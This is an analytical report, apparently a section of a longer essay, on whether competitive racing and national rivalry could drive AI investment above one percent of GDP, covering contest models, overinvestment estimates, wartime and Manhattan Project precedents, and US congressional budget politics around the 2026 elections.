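Here *L* is the smallest number of battles that can settle the contest, and *φ* is the fraction of a prize that each firm expects to keep from a single even battle. In a two-firm Tullock contest *φ* is one quarter. This limit is 75 percent of the prize for a single battle, but 94 percent for a best-of-three and 98 percent for a best-of-five, so it doesn't say much about long races. (The theorem doesn't apply to the all-pay auction, where a tiny increase in spending can turn a certain loss into a certain win.)

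Actual spending is well below the limit. Two firms in a best-of-three series for $10 trillion, with a Tullock contest in each round, each spend $1.6 trillion on the opening round. The winner of that round then spends $1.4 trillion on the second, while the loser spends $0.5 trillion because it needs two more wins. The firms' expected combined spending over the series is $6.4 trillion, compared with $5 trillion for a single round.

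Deng and colleagues also find that spending can come arbitrarily close to the whole prize when leads never last. In one of their examples, a technology keeps changing, and each change forces the leading firm to defend its position against a challenger. The leader has a big advantage in each contest, but over enough contests it will almost certainly lose one. They compare this to Nokia, which dominated mobile phones until the smartphone changed what customers wanted.

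The lead in AI has also changed hands repeatedly, but this result requires a challenger to be so far behind that its position is worth almost nothing, and then to recover. The leading AI developers have stayed within months of each other, and each has kept a large business while behind. AI therefore only partly fits the theorem, so the theorem is only weak evidence that developers will spend nearly the whole prize.

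### The overinvestment estimate from the Bank for International Settlements

In these contests, all spending counts as waste because the prize is the same size whatever the firms spend. Real investment also improves AI and serves customers. *The AI investment race*, a July 2026 Bank for International Settlements working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, compares what racing firms invest with what would be best for society.

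*The AI investment race* models firms that compete over time for a few dominant positions and commit capital partly to gain a head start. Each firm counts the market share it would win but ignores the share its rivals would lose. Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters using company accounts and AI firms' disclosed deals. In the model, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount under conservative assumptions, and about three times the efficient amount where demand is less elastic. When demand is less elastic, customers buy little more as the price falls, so extra capacity is worth less to society, but a firm can still gain by taking customers from its rivals.

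The five hyperscalers are forecast to spend $755 billion on capital investment in 2026. If that were 1.5 times the efficient amount, the efficient amount would be about $500 billion, or 1.6 percent of US GDP; if it were three times, about $250 billion, or 0.8 percent. So even if the sector overinvests badly, the efficient amount could still be around one percent of GDP. This is a rough guide, because some of the $755 billion has nothing to do with AI, and the efficient amount depends on how productive AI turns out to be. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that only a strong improvement in productivity could sustain the boom, and that firms that rush to commit early make a bust more likely.

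If the market has room for more than a few large firms, rivals gain less by taking customers from one another, so they should overinvest less.

### Racing when winning has negative value

Firms can rationally join a race that leaves them worse off on average. Suppose three firms face the $11.5 trillion stakes of the earlier example, in which the winner gains $10 trillion and a loser forfeits $1.5 trillion of existing business. In a Tullock contest, each firm then spends about $2.6 trillion for a one in three chance of winning, and after its costs it loses about $0.2 trillion on average. A firm that drops out loses $1.5 trillion for certain, so all three keep spending, although each would have been better off on average if the technology had been impossible.

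*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the hyperscalers' spending as partly defensive in this way, because a cloud provider that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. It warns that such spending can still destroy value. The investment is justified only if yearly AI revenue covers running costs, the cost of the equipment spread over its useful life, and the return that investors require. If the $755 billion of equipment lasted four years and investors wanted 10 percent, that single year's investment would have to bring in about $264 billion a year, plus enough to pay for power, staff and maintenance. A firm that earned less than this would lose money on the investment even if it kept all its customers.

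Catastrophic risk can also make the expected value of winning negative. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays success. They find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms when there are few of them, but that above a critical number of firms the expected value is negative and they race anyway.

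A firm that leaves the race is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes, as Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026). Suppose AGI would bring the winner $10 trillion but carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that each firm's owners count as a loss of $100 trillion. Building AGI is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or minus $1 trillion, on average, so a firm with no rivals should not build it. If two rivals will build it regardless, leaving the race costs the firm $10 trillion on average. Staying in gives it a one in three chance of the prize and reduces the average loss to $7 trillion, so it should stay as long as that costs less than $3 trillion.

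Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't estimate how much firms will spend. They compare markets with more and fewer firms while holding the industry's total resources fixed, so the number of firms changes how much of those resources goes to speed. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources may make AGI safer, because developers have enough to work on both safety and speed.

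In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and pushing the technology further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other does too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. If each finds out only after a delay, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

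At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Without such an agreement, a developer will keep spending even if its managers believe the race is a mistake, and so will a state that fears a rival will develop transformative AI first.

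### Whether one winner would take the whole prize

How much firms spend on a race depends heavily on how much the winner takes, and writers often assume that the winner takes nearly everything. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the race to build the best AI a winner-take-all game with strong network effects, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024) starts from the observation that the hope of taking the whole market strongly motivates large firms to invest in AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals that deploy AGI too early. It sets *S*, the market share of the firm that comes second, close to zero on the assumption that the winner in AGI would take nearly the whole market.

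Evidence from current products is mostly against this assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI each earn revenue at a rate of at least $50 billion a year, and neither has driven out the other. Network effects also seem weaker for chatbots than for telephones or social media, because a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to someone when a friend starts using it. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, compares the industry to cloud computing, where several firms can succeed but only if they keep up very large investments. Open models also keep catching up, and oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, expects the future of the race to depend on whether leading firms can stop others from copying their models cheaply.

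Some of the prize may go to suppliers, whichever developer wins. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that chip production is the concentrated and powerful part of the industry. It cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips used 9 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 process, one of its most advanced, in 2025 and would use 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027.

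The best argument for a single winner is that self-improving AI could give one developer a growing lead. Silicon Continent treats self-improvement as the extreme case of learning by doing. It predicts that developers will benefit less where customers, such as machine-tool makers, keep control of their own data. Current market shares wouldn't show whether such a lead is coming.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models contests ranging from a lottery to a race that the first to arrive always wins. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by the same factor. With the paper's main settings, a developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, up from one third if all three are level. A lead of 15 weeks, about the longest in the recent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index, raises the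 chance to only about 39 percent.

How hard developers race can depend heavily on how much a lead matters. In Gan's main case, three developers put 50 percent of their computing into research on stronger models and the rest into customers and safety. The research share falls to 8 percent if each month of lead counts half as much, and rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, if each month counts twice as much. These figures are illustrative, because Gan chose the value of a lead so that developers would put half their computing into research. They also concern only how developers divide the computing they have, though a developer with more reason to hurry would presumably want to buy more as well.

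What managers believe about the prize can matter more for their spending than whether they are right. In a Tullock contest, three firms that each expect the winner to take $10 trillion will together spend $6.7 trillion, even if they later split the market three ways. Zuckerberg's fear of building too slowly likewise depends only on his thinking that superintelligence might have a single owner.

### When the extra spending is worth its cost

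A race therefore makes spending of several percent of GDP more likely, if firms can raise the money, but the spending isn't evidence that the result is worth that much. In the Tullock contest, each of three rivals would spend $2.2 trillion whether the race brought the technology forward by two years or by one day.

The value to the world of the extra spending in a race depends on what it adds, such as earlier success. Suppose one developer without rivals would spend $1 trillion and eventually succeed, while three racing developers would spend $6.7 trillion and succeed sooner. If success creates $100 trillion of gains and the discount rate is 8 percent, the race must bring success forward by about nine months to justify the extra $5.7 trillion. Bringing it forward by two years would be worth about $14 trillion, more than twice the extra spending.

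Rivalry can also offset the underinvestment that results when firms keep only 2 to 5 percent of the gains, because fear of losing pushes them to spend more. Whether the two effects cancel out depends on their sizes. Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that racing firms spend well above the efficient amount, but his model doesn't include a technology that could automate most work.

The added danger from a race could easily outweigh the benefit of succeeding sooner. If the race brings success forward by two years, the world gains about $8.6 trillion. At $10 million a life, a 0.25 percentage point increase in extinction risk would cancel that gain, even counting only American lives.

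## Wartime mobilization and national projects as precedents

A government can outspend any firm in a race because it can tax, borrow against future taxes and order factories to change what they make. It would have reason to do so if it believed that transformative AI would decide which country holds military power, since one percent of GDP is little to spend on staying independent.

The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by about 2030. In the chapter *The Project*, he writes that a lead of a few months could decide a war and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He predicts that the US government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028 and that "Congress will appropriate trillions for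 chips and power."

Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a forecast of how frightened officials will behave. His precedent is Covid, when Congress approved spending equal to more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks, though much of that money replaced lost incomes rather than building anything. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he also had a financial interest in the subject.

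### What a military lead would be worth

In the earlier example, a run that adds 10 points to the chance of success is worth $3 trillion to the US government. That figure leaves out security, but the defense budget gives a rough idea of its value. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defense, or 3.2 percent of GDP, and Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump wants $1.5 trillion. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $1 trillion a year forever is worth $12.5 trillion today. If losing an AI race would make all of that spending useless, a project that cut the chance of losing by 10 percentage points would be worth $1.25 trillion for security alone, or 4 percent of GDP.

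The result depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the project's security value falls to $125 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP.

The nuclear precedent gives some reason to doubt the value of a lead in AI. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still built its own bomb. Recent leads in AI have lasted three or four months, which is too short to equip an army with anything new. Aschenbrenner argues, however, that AI will automate AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. A three-month lead would then be worth two and a half years of progress at the old speed. Nobody has yet seen AI accelerate research on anything like that scale, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions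 that need more scrutiny.

### How Aschenbrenner's spending forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth in computing power of the largest training clusters, the sets of chips used for a single training run. The cluster for GPT-4 cost about $500 million in 2022. If the trend continued, the largest cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and more than $1 trillion in 2030, when it would need 100 gigawatts of power, over a fifth of US electricity production. He thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence, or for AGI if AGI proved harder to build than he expected.

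He also forecast the whole world's yearly investment in AI.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Spending or later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | $226 billion (five hyperscalers, all capital expenditure) |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | $755 billion (the same five firms, forecast) |
| 2027 | $1 trillion or more | $1,090 billion (the same five firms, estimate) |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | – |
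| 2030 | about $8 trillion | – |

The hyperscalers' totals cover more than AI, so they make Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2024 look more accurate than it was. But Goldman Sachs's baseline estimate of AI capital expenditure in 2026, inferred from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's sales, is $765 billion. That is about 50 percent more than Aschenbrenner expected, and many people found his number outlandish in 2024.

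His later figures look much less likely. To reach them, spending would have to double in 2028 and double twice more by 2030, reaching about a quarter of US GDP. Goldman Sachs's baseline grows only to $1.6 trillion a year. Epoch AI projects that the hardware behind the largest training runs of 2030 will cost $200 billion, a fifth of the cost of his trillion-dollar cluster. He also expected a large technology company to reach $100 billion of yearly AI revenue by about mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have passed that figure together, but neither has alone.

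In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach scores the essay's predictions and finds them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, since the government has not taken over AI development. Aschenbrenner predicted a takeover by 2028, so he could still be right. So far, private investors have spent more than he forecast, without the government project he thought the technology would bring.

### Peak shares of GDP

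Aschenbrenner argued that $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of GDP, would be dramatic but not unprecedented. The table shows each precedent in its most expensive year. The war figures come from *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (Daggett 2010), and the Manhattan Project and Apollo figures from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Both reports are by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress.

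| Project or war | Peak year | Its share of US GDP | All defense spending that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1946 | 0.4% | 19.2% |
| Apollo program | 1966 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| All of NASA | 1966 | about 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Iraq war | 2008 | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Vietnam War | 1968 | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Korean War | 1952 | 4.2% | 13.2% |
| First World War | 1919 | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| Second World War | 1945 | 35.8% | 37.5% |

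Epoch AI's figure of 0.8 percent of GDP, often given as Apollo's share, covers NASA's whole budget. Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966. Two-thirds of 0.8 percent is more than Apollo's 0.4 percent share, so the two sources evidently use slightly different measures of NASA's spending. The Manhattan Project's share also varies between sources. Tunguz, an investor who compared AI with past projects on his blog, gives 0.9 percent, apparently because he divided the cost of the whole project by a single year's GDP.

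No national project in the table reached one percent of GDP, while every war did. The Iraq war cost 1.0 percent in 2008, although few Americans thought their country's survival depended on it. Daggett warns against reading too much into comparisons across such different periods, but the gap is too wide to depend on the details of the comparison.

The hyperscalers' planned spending in 2026, at 2.4 percent of GDP, is three times NASA's peak and about the same as the Vietnam War's.

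### How the United States spent 37 percent

*Financing Issues and Economic Effects of American Wars* (Labonte and Levit, 2008) describes how the government paid for the Second World War. Military spending rose from 1.7 percent of GDP in 1940 to 37.0 percent in 1943. Taxes rose from 6.8 percent of GDP to 20.9 percent in 1944. Congress turned the income tax, which few people had paid before, into a mass tax, and took up to 90 percent of what it classed as excess profits.

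Taxes still covered much less than half the cost of the war, and in 1943 the government borrowed 30 percent of GDP. It raised about a quarter of its wartime borrowing by selling small war bonds to the public. The Federal Reserve bought more government debt with newly created money, and the government used price controls to suppress the high inflation this would normally have caused. Rationing kept people from buying as many consumer goods as they could afford, so they had to save, and their savings helped finance the debt. Officials steered credit and factories toward war production and cut non-military spending to less than half its prewar level.

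The economy also had a lot of unused capacity. Unemployment was 14.6 percent in 1940, and output grew by about 17 percent a year in 1942 and 1943, so extra production supplied much of the war effort.

Very few of the conditions that made wartime mobilization possible apply to AI. The United States has a rival in China, but the two countries aren't at war. The government has not raised taxes, sold bonds or rationed goods to support AI. It could direct production under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Epoch AI notes that officials used the act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. But idle workers could not quickly make advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The government also has less room to borrow than it did during World War II. Federal debt held by the public reached 108.6 percent of GDP only in 1946, after the war,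 whereas The Next Web reports that US debt has already passed 100 percent.

Smaller buildups are closer to what a state might do about AI. U.S. military spending rose from 5.0 percent of GDP in 1950 to 14.1 percent in 1953. The fighting in Korea never took more than 4.2 percent, so most of the spending went to forces stationed elsewhere or to the ordinary cost of the military. Congress passed two tax increases, in 1950 and 1951, that together raised about 3.2 percent of GDP, plus a new tax on excess profits. The buildup shows that a democracy can quickly move several percent of GDP into a contest with a rival and pay for most of it from current revenue, though in this case a shooting war had already started.

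President Reagan's peacetime buildup raised military spending from 4.9 percent of GDP in 1980 to 6.2 percent in 1986. An increase of that size could fund an AI project costing more than one percent of GDP, but this one was spread over the whole armed forces and took six years. I think it is a better guide than 1943 to how much fear of a rival can raise spending without a war.

### Why the Manhattan Project cost so little

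The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP while the United States was spending more than a third of its output on a war that the bomb might have decided. If expected military advantage were a good predictor of spending, the project's share should have been far higher.

The low share probably reflects what a bomb cost to build, because the government cared more about success than about the price. General Leslie Groves's organization had spent $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times the first estimate of $148 million, and Congress did not stop it. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check," without knowing what the money was for. The project also built plants for two fuels, uranium and plutonium, because nobody knew which would work.

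The Manhattan Project was also cheap compared with the war. The United States spent $296 billion on the war from 1941 to 1945, or about $160 million a day. Shortening the war by two weeks would have saved as much as the project cost. A government that reasoned this way would have paid several times more if it had needed to, so the project's 0.4 percent share of GDP is weak evidence of a limit on what states will pay.

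The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that governments would pay more for AI. Once the project had enough fuel and a working design, more money added little. But an AI developer can always spend ten times as much on a larger training run, so how much it needs is a matter of opinion. Officials were slow to act even on the bomb. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research, after months of waiting, and that until late 1941 a US committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

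The largest costs may come after the initial breakthrough. According to Aschenbrenner, developing the B-29, the bomber that dropped the atomic bombs, cost more than the Manhattan Project. If AI made existing weapons obsolete, replacing them could cost the government far more than training the model.

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s. President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war," yet its funding peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal and a single customer, the government, while energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. AI development also has private customers, and it has no agreed test of success as clear as an explosion or a moon landing.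 Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project therefore doesn't make Congress likely to fund it on a similar scale.

### A national AI project at Apollo's share

In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated that such a program could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. It started by converting the GDP shares of two earlier projects into current dollars. NASA's peak share of 0.8 percent came to $244 billion a year, and the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent came to $122 billion.

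If the government spent $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware, a 100-day run on all of that hardware would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. This assumes the price of Nvidia's H100 chip and that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. Epoch AI also estimated that US buyers would own the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 if Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The published estimate lies between these two figures and is about 500 times the largest run known at the time.

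The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to get most of that for the project, which would mean taking it from others. Dubach reports that waiting times for large gas turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers have sold out through 2027.

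Funding has turned out to be the easy part. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.1 trillion. If half of that buys chips and servers, roughly the proportion Aschenbrenner gives, they will have spent about $570 billion on hardware in two years. Epoch AI's Apollo-sized government project would spend $586 billion in three. Some of the hyperscalers' equipment is abroad or unrelated to AI, but private firms are buying hardware faster than the government would under that project.

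A national project would concentrate computing that is now spread across many developers and customers. Epoch AI estimates that pooling the hyperscalers' chips would multiply the computing available to the largest project four or five times, which would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. Nobody has begun to pool them. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from its mid-2025 size, it will reach only about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2027, so I don't expect a run of 2 × 10²⁹ by then. A war over Taiwan could make the government want such a run much more, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

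Even this project would stay far below Cotra's ceiling for a single run. If the hardware lasts four years, a 100-day run on $586 billion of it would use up about $40 billion of its value, or 0.13 percent of GDP. A 100-day run that used up one percent of GDP would need $4.6 trillion of hardware. Buying that over three years would take almost 5 percent of GDP a year, more than the Korean War cost at its peak. If the run used up the same amount over a full year instead, buying the hardware over three years would take about 1.3 percent of GDP a year, as much as Reagan added to the defense budget.

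## Whether a legislature would appropriate more than one percent of GDP

A US president who wanted a project on that scale would have to get the money from Congress. The table compares one percent of GDP, about $315 billion a year, with what the federal government already spends and collects. Most of the figures are projections from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress. Discretionary spending is the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, unlike Social Security and Medicare, which pay out under standing laws.

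| Federal budget, fiscal year 2026 | Amount | Share of GDP | $315 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discretionary spending | $1,880 billion | 5.9% | 17% |
| Defense | $885 billion | 2.8% | 36% |
| Other discretionary spending | $996 billion | 3.1% | 32% |
| Research and development (requested) | about $180 billion | 0.6% | 173% |
| Net interest on the debt | $1,039 billion | 3.3% | 30% |
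| Corporate income tax receipts | $404 billion | 1.3% | 78% |

The research total is based on the president's request, which includes $112.9 billion for the Pentagon, or 62 percent of it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress gave the five main research agencies more than he requested, according to the service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Even so, canceling every federal research program to pay for AI would free up much less than one percent of GDP.

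Congress could raise $315 billion a year by increasing everyone's income tax by about 11 percent, or it could borrow the money. Collection Industry News' *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (2026) puts the 2026 deficit at $1.99 trillion and the yield on ten-year government bonds at more than 5 percent. At that rate, each year of borrowing another $315 billion would add about $16 billion to annual interest payments, which already exceed the defense budget.

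### How Congress approves money

Congress provides most discretionary money through twelve yearly bills. The president sends a request, committees in the House and Senate write the bills, both chambers pass the same text, and the president signs it. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a minority can stop a popular bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House voted 417 to 3 in September for a bill on who pays for data centers' grid upgrades, but Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57-to-43 vote.

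Congress also often misses its October deadline and passes a temporary measure, which generally continues existing programs and forbids new ones, so a national AI project would have to wait.

Congress can label money as emergency spending, which exempts it from any limits on yearly appropriations. The label doesn't require a sudden crisis. CBO reports that $64 billion of the $67 billion in emergency funding for 2026 came from the 2021 infrastructure law. Emergency bills pass faster mainly because both parties agree on them. In March 2020 the Senate passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, by 96 votes to 0, less than two weeks after the president declared an emergency.

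A party that controls both chambers and the White House can avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule through reconciliation, a procedure for changing taxes and mandatory spending by a simple majority. President Trump asked Congress to pass $350 billion of his 2027 defense budget this way, and CBO says the money is mainly for defense manufacturing and new technology, particularly drones and AI infrastructure.

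That sum is more than one percent of GDP, but the Pentagon couldn't spend it in a year. CBO expects outlays of $15 billion in 2027, a peak of $113 billion (about 0.3 percent of GDP) in 2029, and smaller amounts into the 2030s. If Congress also approved the rest of the defense increase the president requested, total outlays in 2029 would be $364 billion higher than under current law, or about one percent of GDP. A budget watchdog quoted in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) says this is probably the largest yearly increase in defense spending since the Second World War. So the full buildup, across the whole military, would add about as much in 2029 as Cotra's ceiling, and AI would get only part of it.

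Even that request met resistance from both parties. Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* reports that Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, was skeptical of using reconciliation. Chris Coons, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the request "defies the bounds of what is needed."

### Federal spending on AI

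Estimates of federal AI spending depend on what they count. Petersen (2026), in *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities*, reports that agencies requested $3.1 billion for AI research in 2024. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counts AI contracts. Agencies had committed $675 million in the contracts it reviewed from January 2022 to September 2023, and it found another steep rise in those signed up to March 2026. Even if research and contract spending together had grown tenfold since those counts, the total would be less than $40 billion in 2026, or about 0.1 percent of GDP.

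The 2027 request has a few items specifically for AI:

- $4.2 billion for the military's own AI infrastructure, a program that received nothing in 2025 or 2026 and depends entirely on reconciliation, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*;
- $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to Buntz.

The White House has also pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Scientific American (2026) reports that this money will come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding falls. The three sums total at most about $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of GDP. This excludes spending on AI inside weapons programs, which could be much larger.

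The request for military AI infrastructure is also far smaller than the Manhattan Project-like program that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its top recommendation to Congress in 2024. Epoch AI puts the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project at $122 billion a year, roughly 29 times the request.

Officials have been quicker to compare AI to the Manhattan Project than to fund it on that scale. Epoch AI notes that the Energy Department repeatedly made the comparison in 2025. That November, President Trump ordered the department to begin the Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to scientific research, and made the same comparison in his order. But an executive order can't appropriate money, so the mission depends on funding from Congress.

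### China's public spending

China's national legislature has never rejected a budget, so the country's leaders don't need to win a contested vote. But their spending on AI also appears to be well below one percent of GDP. Bank of America analysts estimated in 2025 that the Chinese government would spend about 400 billion yuan, or $56 billion, on AI that year. That is about 0.3 percent of China's GDP and many times what the U.S. government spends directly. The estimate is rough because much of the money passes through local governments and state-backed funds, and some goes to chip factories and power supply.

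If the estimate is right, rivalry has not yet pushed either government to spend one percent of GDP. American officials who want to match China's public funding could do so for less than a fifth of that, and American private investment is already far larger.

### Ways to avoid a large appropriation

A government can also steer private money toward AI, which requires a much smaller appropriation. With a loan guarantee, the Treasury repays the lender if the borrower defaults, and the budget records only the expected loss. If officials expect to lose 5 percent, $315 billion of guarantees needs an appropriation of about $16 billion. But if AI revenue fell short of expectations, many borrowers would default at the same time, and taxpayers could lose far more than $16 billion.

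Tax breaks don't need a yearly vote. Since 2025, firms have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a firm buys $100 billion of chips and would otherwise deduct the cost evenly over five years. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it pays $16.8 billion less tax in the first year and makes up the difference over the next four. At an 8 percent discount rate, the delay is worth only about $2.9 billion. Even if all $755 billion of the hyperscalers' planned investment for 2026 qualified, the subsidy would be worth about $22 billion on the same assumptions.

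The other routes offer less. The government paid for its 10 percent stake in Intel largely with grants Congress had already approved, so it can't repeat such deals on a large scale without new money. It could promise to buy computing from developers, but agencies generally can't sign a contract before Congress has funded it. The Defense Production Act could give a government project priority for chips and turbines, but the government would still have to pay for them.

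Of these routes, therefore, only guarantees could plausibly move one percent of GDP a year, and Congress would still have to authorize the program.

### The November 2026 elections

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will be less supportive of such a program than the current one. Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) calls the House majority the largest since 1992.

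Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026) notes that from January 3, Trump can no longer pass bills with Republican votes alone. If Republicans haven't passed the $350 billion by then, they will need Democratic support for it. Even if every Republican voted for a spending bill, it would need about 45 Democratic votes in the House, and 16 in the Senate to end debate.

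The new majority's AI plans would mostly restrict the technology and make its builders pay. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs as a priority, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes several existing proposals. One would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts cover the grid costs they cause. Another, which is bipartisan, would stop new facilities that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting the construction of new AI data centers.

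Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants to combine rules on electricity, water and secrecy agreements in a single bill. At least a dozen Democrats have backed bans on data centers on public land, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) in American Journal News, a left-leaning outlet. Such a ban would matter for a national project because federal land is the obvious place to build when towns refuse.

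Democrats may not be able to pass restrictions, because Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 31 more votes than Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate. They also have other priorities. ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) lists health care and ending the war in Iran as their first. But their majority could still refuse to fund a project, even if it can't pass restrictions.

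### Voters and data centers

Politicians have reason to think the public agrees with them. American Journal News cites an ABC News poll in which 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centers in the country and 72 percent opposed building them in their own communities. Edwards counts 41 ballot measures on data centers in ten states, and voters backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one. Digital Journal's *US House targets data centers as midterm backlash grows* (2026) attributes the backlash to electricity bills, water use, pollution, noise and tax breaks for rich companies.

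In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had ordered a pause on grid approvals. He lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa (International Business Times, *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms*, 2026), who wants to pause new data-center projects until the state adopts stronger rules (Mint, *US midterm election results*, 2026). Both candidates had therefore supported some kind of halt in a state that has courted the industry.

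The effect of data centers on the election results is less clear. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Edwards reports an analysis in which the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose. But many of them were presumably Republicans, and Mint attributes the party's losses mainly to inflation, the war in Iran and Trump.

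The polls also measure opposition to data centers more than opposition to public spending on AI. People who oppose a nearby data center might accept a government laboratory presented as a way to keep the country safe. They would probably be less willing if it raised their electricity bills, and a project large enough to use one percent of GDP would need many data centers.

### What rivalry with China has produced so far

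Trump opposes slowing AI, and AsiaOne quotes him as offering to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing it. But he can block restrictions without asking Congress for money, and so far he has relied mostly on private firms to pay for the buildout.

Congress takes the rivalry seriously too. In November 2026, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. One version would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them from abroad. Export controls appeal to legislators because they cost the Treasury almost nothing. If they keep China behind, they also weaken the case for an expensive American project.

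Some AI executives have weakened it further. ANI reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman had endorsed Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. A committee would struggle to approve an urgent $315 billion for faster development while the people who would probably run the project were asking for more time. Officials who share the executives' fears could still argue that the government should take over the work to make it safer, but that argument supports government control more directly than it supports a larger budget.

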